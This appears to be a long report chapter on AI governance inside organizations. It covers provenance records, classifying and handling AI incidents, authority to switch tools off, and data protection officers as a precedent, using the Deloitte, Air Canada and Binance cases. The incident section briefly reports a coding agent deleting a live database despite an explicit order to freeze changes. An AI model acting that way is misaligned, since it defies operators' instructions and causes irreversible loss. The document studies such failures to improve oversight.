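The Australian government has since tightened its rules for contractors. Suppliers on two government-wide panels will have to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, and they will remain fully responsible for the result whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. However, Deloitte did disclose the AI it planned to use on the code, and a declaration at the start could easily have missed a shortcut that the team took at the end. The model clauses described in Mallesons' *The DTA’s model AI clauses* would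 suit this case better because they require written approval before a supplier uses an AI system, though busy staff may not seek approval for a task like formatting footnotes.

Even the responsible company can be hard to identify. Deloitte also wrote a health care report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). According to Canadian Accountant, the province's accounting regulator said in May 2026 that it could not investigate because the contract was with Deloitte Inc. and not Deloitte LLP.

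### Who benefits from the record

Responsibility for provenance records may lack an owner because few people inside an organization gain anything from them. This explanation fits the Deloitte team well. A note about the citations would have taken time, invited a stricter review and perhaps led the client to question the fee. The benefits would have gone to the reviewer, the department and the academics whose names appeared on invented works. Like the handler who is paid by the claim, the team would have had to take time from work that the company rewards, and the note could also have embarrassed the person writing it. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation, given the training and the policy.

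The explanation works less well for data and models. Engineers need version numbers to find faults, and lawyers need to know the terms on which the company got its data as soon as someone disputes them. Deloitte's leaders would also have benefited greatly from a note that prevented the errors. It is more accurate to say that the person who has to make the record rarely benefits at the time.

It is also possible that some records aren't worth making. Suppose the insurer's handlers spend one minute per letter noting whether AI wrote any of it. For 10,000 letters a month, that takes 167 hours. The insurer then learns that the chatbot has been giving customers the wrong deadline for appeals. Without the notes, staff must reread a month's letters at five minutes each, which takes 833 hours. With them, they reread only the 1,000 letters that contain AI text, which takes 83 hours. The notes save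 750 hours, so they pay for themselves only if something like this happens at least every four or five months. (This ignores the harm to customers who wait longer for a correction, which could easily tip the balance.)

If the letter-writing software logs the use of AI automatically, keeping a record takes almost no effort and is worthwhile even if failures are rare. The most useful owner may therefore be whoever can change that software, rather than the handlers. But automatic logs cover only the tools an organization provides. Text from an employee's or consultant's private chatbot looks like any other text, so the organization has to rely on people to declare it.

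People have more reason to record how they use AI once someone asks for the record. In October 2025, the Department of Finance asked Deloitte how it had made sure that its other work did not contain similar undetected errors. A firm that had recorded which reports used AI, and for what, would have known which ones to check.

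## Handling AI incidents

Many AI failures, like the dead links in Deloitte's report, first look like ordinary problems such as a formatting error, a slow month or an annoyed customer. Security, privacy and customer service teams each have a procedure for their own problems, but an AI failure may not fit any of them. Even when somebody recognizes the failure, the organization may not have given anyone clear authority to switch off a system that earns money.

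### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is any event in which the use of AI causes harm or nearly does, even without a security breach. The OECD's definition, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses in a survey of companies, also includes harm from developing AI but leaves out near misses. A deployer should record near misses too, because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

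| Category | Question it answers | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident | Has something compromised the secrecy, accuracy or availability of systems or data? | An intruder copies claim files |
| Personal data breach | Has a failure of security led to the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data? | A medical report goes to the wrong customer |
| Product defect | Is something wrong with the product itself, whoever uses it? | The vendor's tool misreads dates for all its customers |
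| Customer complaint | Is somebody unhappy, rightly or not? | A customer asks why a payment is late |
| AI incident | Did the use of AI cause harm, or nearly? | The sorting tool holds up honest claims |

One event can belong in several rows, because the questions are about different things. If the reporting form lets staff tick only one box, some events will go to a team that can deal with only part of them.

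### Three hard cases

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a refund is available when it isn't. Nobody has attacked the chatbot or exposed any data, so customer service sees an ordinary complaint and may settle it with an apology. The wrong answer is also an AI incident, because the customer relied on it and lost money, and the chatbot may be giving other people the same answer. If the airline gave the chatbot an outdated policy, the vendor's software may not be defective.

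A screening tool that drifts against one group may produce no complaints, since each applicant sees only their own rejection. The start of the incident is also hard to identify. Suppose a recruitment tool that used to pass 30% of both men and women now passes 30% of men and 24% of women. With 400 applicants of each sex a month, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one month in 18. If the gap lasts for two months, chance alone would produce it less than 1 time in 100. Someone has to decide beforehand how large a gap triggers an investigation. Otherwise, staff can keep monitoring the gap indefinitely without investigating it.

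When an AI agent deletes customer records with valid credentials, the loss is obvious, but the deletion looks like authorized work. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit order to freeze changes (Iyer, *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, 2026). Security staff who look for an intruder will not find one, and may hand the problem to whoever runs the agent. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental destruction, so if the records contained personal data, the privacy team might have 72 hours to report the loss even though no outsider was involved.

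### Seven steps and who decides

Security teams already have a routine for handling incidents, and most of it also suits AI. But each step requires a decision that existing teams can easily leave to one another.

| Step | Decision | How the insurer's teams could leave it to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How big a change in the tool's results deserves a look | IT checks that the tool is running and assumes that claims checks the results, while claims assumes that IT would spot a fault |
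| Classify | Whether this is an AI incident, and how serious | Security finds no intruder and passes the matter to customer service, which answers each complaint separately |
| Stop | Whether to turn the tool off, limit it or leave it alone | IT could turn it off but waits for claims, and claims waits for proof from the vendor |
| Preserve evidence | What to save before anyone changes anything | IT and legal each think that the vendor has the logs |
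| Notify | Whom to tell, and when each deadline began | Privacy and legal both wait for claims to establish the facts |
| Repair | Who finds and compensates the customers already affected | The vendor fixes the model, and nobody goes back over the old claims |
| Learn | What to change, and who checks that it changed | Each team closes its own ticket |

An organization that uses a vendor's AI can easily lose evidence of an incident, because it may never be able to run a version again once the vendor withdraws it. It should therefore save the inputs, outputs, settings and version number before asking the vendor for a fix. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for providers, who must inform the authorities of a serious incident before changing the system in ways that could affect a later investigation.

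Repair also includes correcting the effects of the model's errors. Iyer describes a case in which a supplier goes back to an earlier model after its customer has already updated records and sent letters based on the faulty one. Restoring the earlier model doesn't correct the records or letters, and that work may not be assigned to anyone.

### Who may switch it off

The decision to stop using an AI tool is probably the hardest to assign, because stopping immediately disrupts the department's work, while most of the benefit goes to customers. An IT administrator who turns off the sorting tool unnecessarily will have to explain the backlog, but will probably not have to explain anything if they leave it on.

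In *Who’s in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026) argues that every AI tool needs a named owner who is "empowered to suspend unsafe use". Vincze sells compliance services, but this requirement matches the test of ownership. Vincze does not specify how sure the owner should be before suspending use.

Suppose the insurer suspects that the ten extra claims entering its fraud queue each day are honest. If it is right, and each wrongly delayed claim costs $200 in compensation and extra work, leaving the tool on costs $2,000 a day. Turning it off would mean sorting all 333 daily claims by hand, which would cost about $1,330 at six minutes per claim and $40 an hour. On these figures, the head of claims should turn the tool off only if at least two-thirds sure that it is at fault.

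The insurer could instead keep the tool running and have somebody check the 23 or so claims a day that it sends to the fraud queue. At 15 minutes each, this costs about $230 a day, so it is worth doing even if the chance of a fault is only about 12%. An organization that considers only a full shutdown or no action will therefore tend to act too late. Organizations could let whoever is on duty limit a tool for two days without asking anyone, and leave a full shutdown to the tool's owner.

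### Alarms without authority

Iyer's July 2026 paper examines what happens when nobody has this kind of authority. It models three types of engineering team: one that runs conventional software, one that mixes software and AI, and one whose AI agents act largely on their own. For each possible failure, a team gets 0 to 2 points each for its ability to detect the failure, contain it, and escalate it to someone accountable. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low coverage.

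In one scenario, an alarm goes off but no one has the authority to restore the earlier version. In another, a supplier updates its model, and individual results vary more while the average stays the same. No alarm goes off at the supplier or its customer, so detection scores 0. Containment scores 1 because the supplier can restore the old model once somebody finds the cause. Escalation scores 0 because nobody is accountable for the interface between the two organizations. The total is 1.

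The agent team had five failures with low coverage, and nobody was accountable in four of them, while the conventional and mixed teams had no such failures. All five disappeared, with no new alarms or powers, when Iyer gave the agent team owners for what each tool is supposed to do, the agents' sequences of actions, and the boundary with other teams.

The model assumes from the start that agent teams lack those three owners, so it offers only limited support for naming owners and can't show how many real teams lack them. Iyer also scored each team only on failures it could have. When the model counted every failure for every team, the conventional team had the most gaps. A panel of three senior engineering managers recognized nearly all of the paper's categories and scenarios from practice, though a panel that small is weak evidence. Two of them wanted the proposed fix for the boundary problem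 but said they "do not see it happening".

Iyer's most useful suggestion for a deployer is to detect changes directly instead of relying on a record of them. The insurer could do this even if the vendor's release notes kept going to the wrong person. It receives about 1,000 claims every three days, of which the old model sent about 40 to the fraud queue and the new one sends about 70. With the old model, an alarm set at 60 would go off by chance about once in five years. With the new one, it would have about a 90% chance of going off in the first three days. (A big storm might also set it off by changing the mix of claims, which would cost somebody an hour or two of checking.)

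### The insurer's incident, with and without an owner

The times below are invented. In both columns, the vendor changes the model at 02:00 on day 1, and the contract manager files the release notes that morning.

| Step | Nobody owns the incident | The tool's owner has an alarm and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 30, when the head of claims sees the monthly figures | Day 4, 08:00, when the alarm goes off |
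| Classify | Day 31, after IT and security both report that nothing is wrong | Day 4, 09:30, when the owner finds the release notes |
| Stop | Day 34, when executives agree to have staff check every fraud referral | Day 4, 10:00, when the owner orders the same check |
| Preserve evidence | Day 36, after the vendor has withdrawn the old version | Day 4, 11:00, when IT saves the tool's results and the owner asks the vendor to keep the old version |
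| Notify | Day 40, when the insurer writes to customers | Day 4, 15:00, when legal confirms that no reporting deadline has begun; letters go out the next day |
| Repair | From day 41, for about 330 claims | From day 5, for about 30 claims |
| Learn | Each team closes its ticket | Day 20, when the vendor agrees to send future notices to the owner |

Both versions of the insurer respond by having a person check each referral. Their results differ mainly because one notices the problem 26 days earlier. Authority to act saves another four days, or about 40 claims, and would save more at a company whose executives took longer to agree.

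### Deadlines that start from different events

In the EU, the insurer's delays would probably not trigger either of the main reporting deadlines. The delays involve no security breach, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not sorting home and motor claims. Other events can trigger several deadlines.

| Duty | What starts it | Deadline | Applies from |
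|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organization becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible | May 2018 |
| GDPR: tell the people affected | The breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay | May 2018 |
| AI Act: the deployer of a high-risk system tells the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | The deployer identifies a serious incident | Immediately | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
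| AI Act: the provider of a high-risk system reports to the authorities | The provider finds that the system caused the serious incident, or probably did | Immediately, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident (10 for a death, 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure) | In practice, the same dates |

The dates in the last two rows reflect the July 2026 amendment, which postponed the high-risk rules. A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's duty to report.

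Suppose that at 09:00 on a Monday in late 2028, a hospital discovers that its scan-reading software has put one patient's results in another patient's record. This is probably a personal data breach, so the hospital has until 09:00 on Thursday to report it. On Friday, after that deadline has passed, its doctors conclude that the second patient received the wrong treatment and suffered serious harm. That makes it a serious incident under the AI Act, so the hospital must now tell the provider immediately.

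The hospital might have had only a serious incident if the software had instead missed a tumor, or only a data breach if a nurse had caught the mixed-up record before treatment. The hospital's data protection officer would usually advise on the privacy deadline, but someone also has to recognize the medical harm as an AI incident. Whoever coordinates the response should write down when the hospital learned each fact, because the deadlines depend on those times.

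Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require a deployer to report a hiring tool that discriminates, even though the deployer may have to report a leak of customers' addresses within 72 hours.

### How often incidents happen

Because few rules require organizations to report AI incidents, public counts rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That increase of about 55% followed a 56.4% increase the year before, reported in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Human editors review each case, and the database is skewed toward English-language news and prominent events.

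The OECD's monitor automatically collects news reports in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. It therefore finds nearly as many incidents in a typical month as the database records in a year.

Neither count provides much information about deployers. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025 in detail. Two are scams in which criminals used AI against the public, and the third involves a chatbot on its own developer's social network. The insurer's delayed claims probably wouldn't appear in either collection unless a journalist wrote about them.

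The share of companies that report AI incidents varies widely between surveys. In a survey that the AI Index ran with McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. In EY's September 2026 survey, 36% reported an incident with material negative effects. EY surveyed large US companies a year later, which may explain some of the gap. Only 3% to 5% of the AI Index respondents said they didn't know whether they had had an incident, which seems low given how many companies can't track their AI.

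Organizations that had AI incidents had more of them in 2025, with half reporting three to five, up from 30% the year before. They also seem to have become less confident in their responses. The share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share rating it "good" fell from 39% to 24%. Probably only organizations that had incidents gave these ratings, so a small group may account for the drop. These organizations could be handling incidents worse, facing harder ones, or judging themselves more strictly. A quarter of respondents credited their responsible AI policies with reducing incidents, but a company that doesn't look for incidents would find it hard to know whether it was having fewer.

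### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages.

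The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Iyer lists the case as an example of disputed ownership. The airline's argument would have left the chatbot's answer without an owner, since a chatbot can't pay a refund or correct itself.

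Air Canada could have handled this as an incident a year earlier. According to the decision, an employee admitted to Moffatt in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But the airline still treated the refund request as a complaint and refused it. Under an incident process, staff would also have checked how many other customers had received the same answer and decided who would pay them back.

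### Binance's own AI tool

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies it. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attackers first gained access to an employee's computer. On October 20, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help take control of two more employees' systems.

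*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company's security software missed the September intrusion and that the company discovered the theft because of large transfers. Someone watching for unusual use of the AI tool might have had nine days to raise the alarm, though the attackers' use may not have looked unusual.

Binance also lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access while the theft was under way. A plan that stated who could revoke which access might have helped, though an AI specialist would have helped little. In June, the company had responded to a related intrusion by replacing the affected device, but this did not end the incident because the attackers had already learned about other members of the development team.

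The classification of the theft changed during the investigation. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of October 30 pointed to an engineer's laptop, and the longer account of November 3 also listed compromised internal AI tools. The theft was an AI incident as well as a security incident, and a review that covered only laptops and passwords would have missed part of how it happened. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has since hired three outside firms to review its security.

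In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said that the victim's own AI was the only new element in the attack and that no other step needed a model. Segal also gave a reason for silence other than the bystander effect. The attackers used a fake job interview, so an employee who reported a suspicion would have to admit to looking for another job. Segal did not know whether this happened at Binance, but advised companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

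### A separate team or the security team

Many organizations would find it easiest to extend the security team's process to AI. In the AI Index survey, information security was already the function most often in charge of AI governance, at 21% of organizations, compared with 17% for dedicated AI roles. Security teams often have people on call at night, experience preserving evidence and some authority to disconnect systems. The Binance case supports this option, because separate security and AI teams would have had to agree on whose incident it was while the money was leaving.

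The main argument against having the security team handle AI incidents is that security staff look for intruders. The insurer's delayed claims, the airline's wrong answer and the biased screening tool would not set off their alarms, and the staff may not be able to judge whether a 6-point gap between men and women is unfair or due to chance. They also rarely have the authority to stop another department's tool. An AI incident team could bring together people who understand models, discrimination law and the business.

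But such a team might have little to do. In the AI Index survey, 79% of the organizations that had incidents in 2025 reported five or fewer. A team that meets a few times a year will be slow during an incident, and it adds another handover. The low counts may partly reflect poor detection. If so, the organization needs better detection before it needs a new team.

Most deployers would probably do better to let the security team run the process and give it AI triggers that don't depend on an intruder, such as a jump in fraud referrals or several complaints about the same tool. Each tool's owner would decide whether to stop it, and analysts and lawyers would join when needed. A hospital group or bank with hundreds of consequential systems may have enough incidents for a separate team to stay practiced. Either kind of organization can test its arrangement by calling the person on duty on a Sunday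 night, describing a faulty tool, and timing how long it takes to reach somebody who can turn it off.

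## The data protection officer as a precedent

Personal data created a similar ownership problem long before AI did, because it also passes through every department and many suppliers. One European response was the data protection officer (DPO), an independent adviser and monitor whom the GDPR requires many organizations to appoint. The DPO looks for problems with personal data and can report them directly to senior management. The role is an obvious model for AI, and many organizations have already given AI work to their privacy staff. But a DPO does not own the risk, because the organization keeps the duties and makes the decisions. An officer who starts making those decisions can no longer check them independently.

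### From a German law to a European one

West Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 1977 required a company to appoint a data protection officer to check its compliance if at least five of its employees regularly processed personal data by computer. The officer reported directly to management and took no instructions on how to apply their expertise. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 made appointing an officer optional. Countries could excuse a company from registering its data processing with the authorities if it appointed an independent officer.

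Companies in the US created a similar job although no general law required it. The data broker Acxiom often gets credit for appointing the first chief privacy officer, in 1991, and IBM appointed one in 2000. In health care, however, federal rules have required hospitals and health insurers to name a "privacy official" since 2003. That official develops and implements privacy policies, which is closer to an owner's job than the German officer's work is.

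The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, spread the German approach across the EU.

### An adviser with protection but no power to decide

Article 37 requires an organization to have an officer if it is a public body, if its main business involves monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or if its main business involves large-scale use of criminal records or of sensitive data such as health records. A public hospital and a city government need one. So does almost any insurer, since the EU regulators' guidelines give insurers' customer data as an example of large-scale processing. Countries can require officers in other cases too. When the GDPR took effect, Germany required one wherever at least ten people regularly processed personal data by computer, and it raised the threshold to 20 in 2019.

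Under Article 39, the officer informs and advises the organization and its staff, monitors compliance, advises on impact assessments when asked, and deals with the regulator. Monitoring includes checking "the assignment of responsibilities", so part of the officer's job is to notice when a privacy task has no owner. The role resembles the independent office that Thompson proposed in response to the problem of many hands.

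Under Article 38 of the GDPR, the organization must involve the data protection officer early, provide resources, and give no instructions about how to do the job. It may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing that job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

By the test of ownership, a DPO should have the information and the resources but lacks the authority to decide how the organization uses personal data, and does not answer for the result. The regulators' guidelines state that DPOs are not personally responsible if the organization breaks the law. They also recommend that an organization write down its reasons whenever it rejects the officer's advice. Doing the same for AI would take little effort and would make it harder for executives to ignore a warning and later deny having heard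 it.

### Privacy counterparts to three of the four tasks

The GDPR already requires organizations to do something like three of the four AI tasks, but only for personal data.

| GDPR duty | What the organization must do | AI task it resembles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of processing (Article 30) | List how it uses personal data, with the purpose, the kinds of people and data, and who receives the data | AI inventory | Tools that use no personal data, the model and version, and a named owner for each entry |
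| Contracts with processors (Article 28) | Choose suppliers that protect data properly, and sign contracts covering instructions, security, subcontractors and audits | Overseeing vendor AI | Whether the supplier's tool gives accurate and fair results |
| Breach notification (Article 33) | Report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, and keep a record of every breach | Handling AI incidents | Harm without a failure of security |

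Article 28 comes close to solving the vendor problem, as the insurer's model swap shows. A "processor" is a supplier that handles personal data on an organization's behalf, and it needs the organization's written authorization to bring in another processor. If that authorization is general, the supplier must announce each addition or replacement in advance and give the organization a chance to object. Suppose the insurer's vendor sends claim details to the AI laboratory whose model it rents. The vendor must tell the insurer before switching to a different laboratory, but Article 28 requires no such notice for a newer model from the same laboratory, because the processor stays the same. The insurer could use a similar clause that also covers model changes.

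Article 33 also requires the organization to document every breach, including those too minor to report, so the regulator can later check whether it was right not to report them. Few AI incident procedures seem to include a similar requirement. A log of AI incidents would show whether somebody had looked at the fraud queue and decided it was normal, or whether nobody had looked.

Data protection rules cover provenance only in part. People can ask where an organization got their data, and an organization that got it from someone else must usually tell them the source. The rules have no comparable requirement to disclose which model produced a letter or whether a handler edited it.

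All these duties belong to the organization. The regulators' guidelines allow a DPO to keep the record of processing, but the organization remains responsible for it. An insurer that names the DPO as the owner of its supplier contracts has therefore misread the law and probably has no owner for them.

### The rule against checking your own decisions

The leading case on conflicts of interest concerned an employee rather than a manager. The man, called FC in the judgment, worked for the German chipmaker X-FAB and chaired its works council, the body that represents staff. In 2015 he also became DPO for the company, its parent and other subsidiaries in Germany. The companies removed him from that role in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. FC sued to keep the position and won in two courts before Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU's Court of Justice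 (CJEU) for guidance.

The CJEU held in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) that a data protection officer may have other duties, but none that would lead the officer to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer must review those choices independently. National courts decide case by case, looking at how the organization works and what its policies say. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled against FC, who also chaired the works council, because a works council decides which employee data to request from the employer and what to do with it.

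The CJEU also accepted a German rule that lets an employer dismiss a DPO only for just cause, even when the reason is unrelated to the officer's work. But national rules can't force a company to keep an officer who is unqualified or whose independence is compromised by a conflict of interest.

Regulators had reached similar conclusions earlier. Matheson's *Two hats many clashes* traces the court's test to guidance that EU regulators issued before the GDPR took effect. In 2020, Belgium's authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The authority reasoned that the head of a department, even one with an oversight role, decides how that department uses personal data. In 2022, Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 against part of an e-commerce group. Its DPO was also managing director of two companies that processed customer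 data for it, so the DPO was supposed to check work done under their own direction. The authority had warned the company a year earlier and found no change. Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all* reports that Norway's regulator later followed the X-FAB reasoning in a fine of 4 million kroner.

None of these decisions was about AI, but the test applies to it easily. A DPO who sits on an AI committee and votes to approve the insurer's sorting tool has helped decide how the company processes customers' data. If a customer later complains about the tool, the DPO has to review their own vote. The entries in the table come from applying the court's test, and a judge might decide some of them differently.

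| AI task | What a DPO could probably do | What would probably create a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keep the list and challenge departments about gaps | Decide which tools the organization may use |
| Vendor AI | Comment on the contract and review the test results | Choose the vendor or approve the tool |
| Incidents | Advise on whether to notify the regulator, and review the response afterwards | Decide whether the tool keeps running |
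| Provenance | Check that staff recorded where personal data came from | Decide which customers' data goes into a model |

The right-hand column mostly lists the decisions an owner has to make. An owner needs authority over the AI, but a DPO has to stay out of those decisions to remain independent, at least where the AI uses personal data, so one person can't do both jobs. An organization needs an owner who can switch off the sorting tool and a second person who can question the decision to keep using it.

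Small organizations may not be able to afford two people. The GDPR lets companies in a group share an officer, as the companies in X-FAB's group did, and lets an organization hire an outside one under a service contract. An outsider knows less about the business, but one who checks the tools independently for a few days a month is probably better than a full-time officer who audits tools they approved.

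### What 17,000 replies found

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether data protection officers (DPOs) have the position and means the GDPR requires. They contacted organizations and DPOs in the public and private sectors across the European Economic Area and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the EU's authorities together, called the results encouraging in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

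Most officers said they had clearly defined tasks, the necessary skills and the means to do the job. Most received no instructions on how to do it. They reported that their organizations usually consulted them, gave them enough information and followed their opinions fairly often. But the authorities found organizations that had no DPO even though the law required one. Some officers had too little money or expertise, some had not been given all the tasks the law requires, and others lacked independence or had no reporting line to top management. The EDPB concluded that too many officers were still in a weak position.

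These replies probably make the role look somewhat stronger than it is. Officers and their employers were answering the regulators who supervise them, so an officer who takes orders from the head of IT had a reason not to mention it. Organizations that had never appointed an officer had little reason to reply. Even so, no survey of AI governance has covered in such detail, and with so many respondents, whether a responsible person can do the job. The data protection survey was about officers' working conditions, so it can't show whether personal data became any safer.

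Newer surveys cover privacy staff in general rather than DPOs. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) presents a survey of privacy professionals conducted for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). About 70% of respondents at European organizations said their organization had at least one DPO, compared with 40% at North American organizations. Overall, 91% were at least somewhat confident that their organization could comply with privacy rules, although 55% reported five or more obstacles to doing so.

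The work also seems to be getting harder. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit, security and governance workers, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals, and 65% said the job was more stressful than five years ago. The most common source of stress was rapidly changing technology, which 71% named, up from 63% a year earlier.

### Do privacy officers change what companies do?

The best-known evidence that they can comes from *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by law professor Kenneth Bamberger and information scholar Deirdre Mulligan, who interviewed privacy leaders in the US, Germany, France, Spain and the UK. The most influential officers were in the US and Germany. They had access to senior executives, joined discussions about new products early, and worked through colleagues in the business units. In France and Spain, privacy work centered more on paperwork for the regulator.

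Germany required companies to appoint an officer and the US generally did not, so a legal duty can't explain this pattern. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the influence of American officers largely to outside pressure. The FTC could punish unfair or deceptive practices without defining them in advance, and state laws forced companies to announce data breaches. Executives therefore needed someone who could predict what regulators and customers would object to next. If this is right, an AI officer may be much less useful to a company that faces no such pressure.

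Their sample is the main weakness. They chose people whom others in the field regarded as leaders, which is a good way to learn what a strong privacy officer does but gives little evidence of how common such officers are.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman reached a gloomier conclusion after interviewing engineers, designers and lawyers in the same kind of company. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) reports that the privacy officers' ambitious ideas often did not reach the teams that built products. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) goes further, arguing that privacy offices, impact assessments and training often become symbols of compliance that protect the company whether or not they protect anyone's privacy.

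This argument builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on US employers. Her book *Working Law* (2016) describes how companies responded to vague civil rights laws by creating antidiscrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. Judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Companies thus helped define what counted as obeying the law. The same could happen with AI if a court or regulator accepts an inventory and a named officer as proof of care without checking what problems they caught.

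Edelman's evidence leaves open the possibility that some of these structures have real effects. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programs at 708 US workplaces over three decades. Making particular staff or committees responsible for diversity was followed by the broadest increases in the number of women and Black people in management. Training and performance evaluations had the least effect, but they worked better at workplaces that had also made somebody responsible. The workplaces chose their own programs, so better employers may have been more likely to assign responsibility. Diversity in management is also easier to count than good data protection. The study is still some of the best evidence from any field that putting someone in charge can change results.

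The two sides of the privacy debate disagree less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan studied officers at their most effective, and Waldman studied how much of the officers' influence reached the employees below them. A capable officer could persuade the chief executive and still have no effect on an engineer with a deadline. DPOs report that their organizations usually follow their advice, which is mild evidence against the symbolic view, which implies that their advice changes little. But advice is easy to follow if the officer asks only for a new paragraph in the privacy notice.

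An organization can test whether its data protection officer influences decisions by looking for ones the officer changed, such as a product it delayed, a vendor it rejected or a use of data it stopped. If the officer has reviewed 200 projects and changed none of them, either the officer's colleagues are unusually careful or the role is symbolic.

### AI work on the privacy team's desk

Most privacy teams now do some AI governance. In the 2024 survey by Jones and colleagues, more than 80% of privacy teams had gained responsibilities beyond privacy, and 55% of privacy professionals worked in teams with AI governance duties. Among chief privacy officers, 69% had personally taken on such duties. *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, by the consultant Troester-Falk, cites an IAPP salary survey in which 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance by 2025. The increase from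 55% is uncertain because the two surveys asked different groups. The 2024 report also gives a figure of 68%, but only for people who had already received extra duties.

Privacy teams work on AI governance much more often than they lead it. In the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, based on more than 670 responses from spring 2024, privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organizations. Legal and compliance teams also led at 22%, and IT led at 17%. The IAPP's respondents are largely privacy professionals, so even 22% may be too high. The security chiefs IANS surveyed mostly named other executives. In AdExchanger's 2026 interview *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, the IAPP's Ashley Casovan acknowledged the bias in the IAPP's sample and said that no consistent model exists yet. Some organizations add AI to the privacy staff's duties, while others move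 the privacy lead to AI full time and have someone else take over privacy.

The IAPP observes that the first department to raise AI governance with management ended up responsible for it, and this was often the privacy team. At the recruitment company Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of advanced analytics as early as 2018 and involved the IT department. The legal and data protection department now runs AI governance. IBM assigned responsible AI to its Chief Privacy Office, which extended its privacy assessment tools to cover AI and eventually changed its name. This can work well when the department that raised the issue also gets staff and authority, but other departments learn that whoever mentions a problem will have to solve it.

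Privacy teams that lead AI governance have not always received much money for it. Where privacy led, 66% of organizations had an AI governance budget below $100,000, about the same as where legal or IT led, and only 8% were hiring AI governance professionals. The median salary for people who work in both privacy and AI governance is $169,700 (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025, *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*), so most of these budgets would not cover one such salary, although some organizations may count salaries separately. The median for people who work only in privacy is $123,000. The difference may partly reflect seniority, but it gives privacy staff a reason to accept AI work even when they have no time for it.

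Suppose the insurer's two privacy specialists have 3,200 working hours a year, and privacy takes 2,900 of them. The insurer then asks them to review 60 AI use cases. Each use case takes 12 hours for the first review and three hours for each of two vendor changes a year, which adds 1,080 hours of work. The specialists have only 300 hours left, so in the first year they must skip nearly three-quarters of the AI work or more than a quarter of the privacy work. In the second year, with ten new use cases, the AI work falls to 540 hours and the shortfall to 240. Temporary help would cover most of the gap, but without it, the specialists may get into the habit of approving tools after a glance.

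Troester-Falk recommends that privacy teams sort the work before accepting it. They can keep the tasks they already know how to do, such as assessing risks and questioning vendors, and learn what is new. For example, a customer's request to delete data becomes harder to honor if a vendor has already trained a model on that data. They should pass testing for attacks to the security team and testing for bias to data scientists, and buy what nobody inside the organization can provide. But the other team may be overloaded or may not exist, in which case the work tends to stay with the privacy team and "can dilute the privacy function over time". Troester-Falk wants each handover in writing because spoken agreements rarely survive a reorganization.

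The IAPP considers privacy teams a good choice to lead AI governance, partly because respondents were more confident of complying with the EU's AI Act at organizations where privacy teams led it. At those organizations 67% were confident, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT led. This is weak support, since many respondents were rating their own team. Privacy staff may also know the law better than IT staff, which would make them more confident without making the AI safer.

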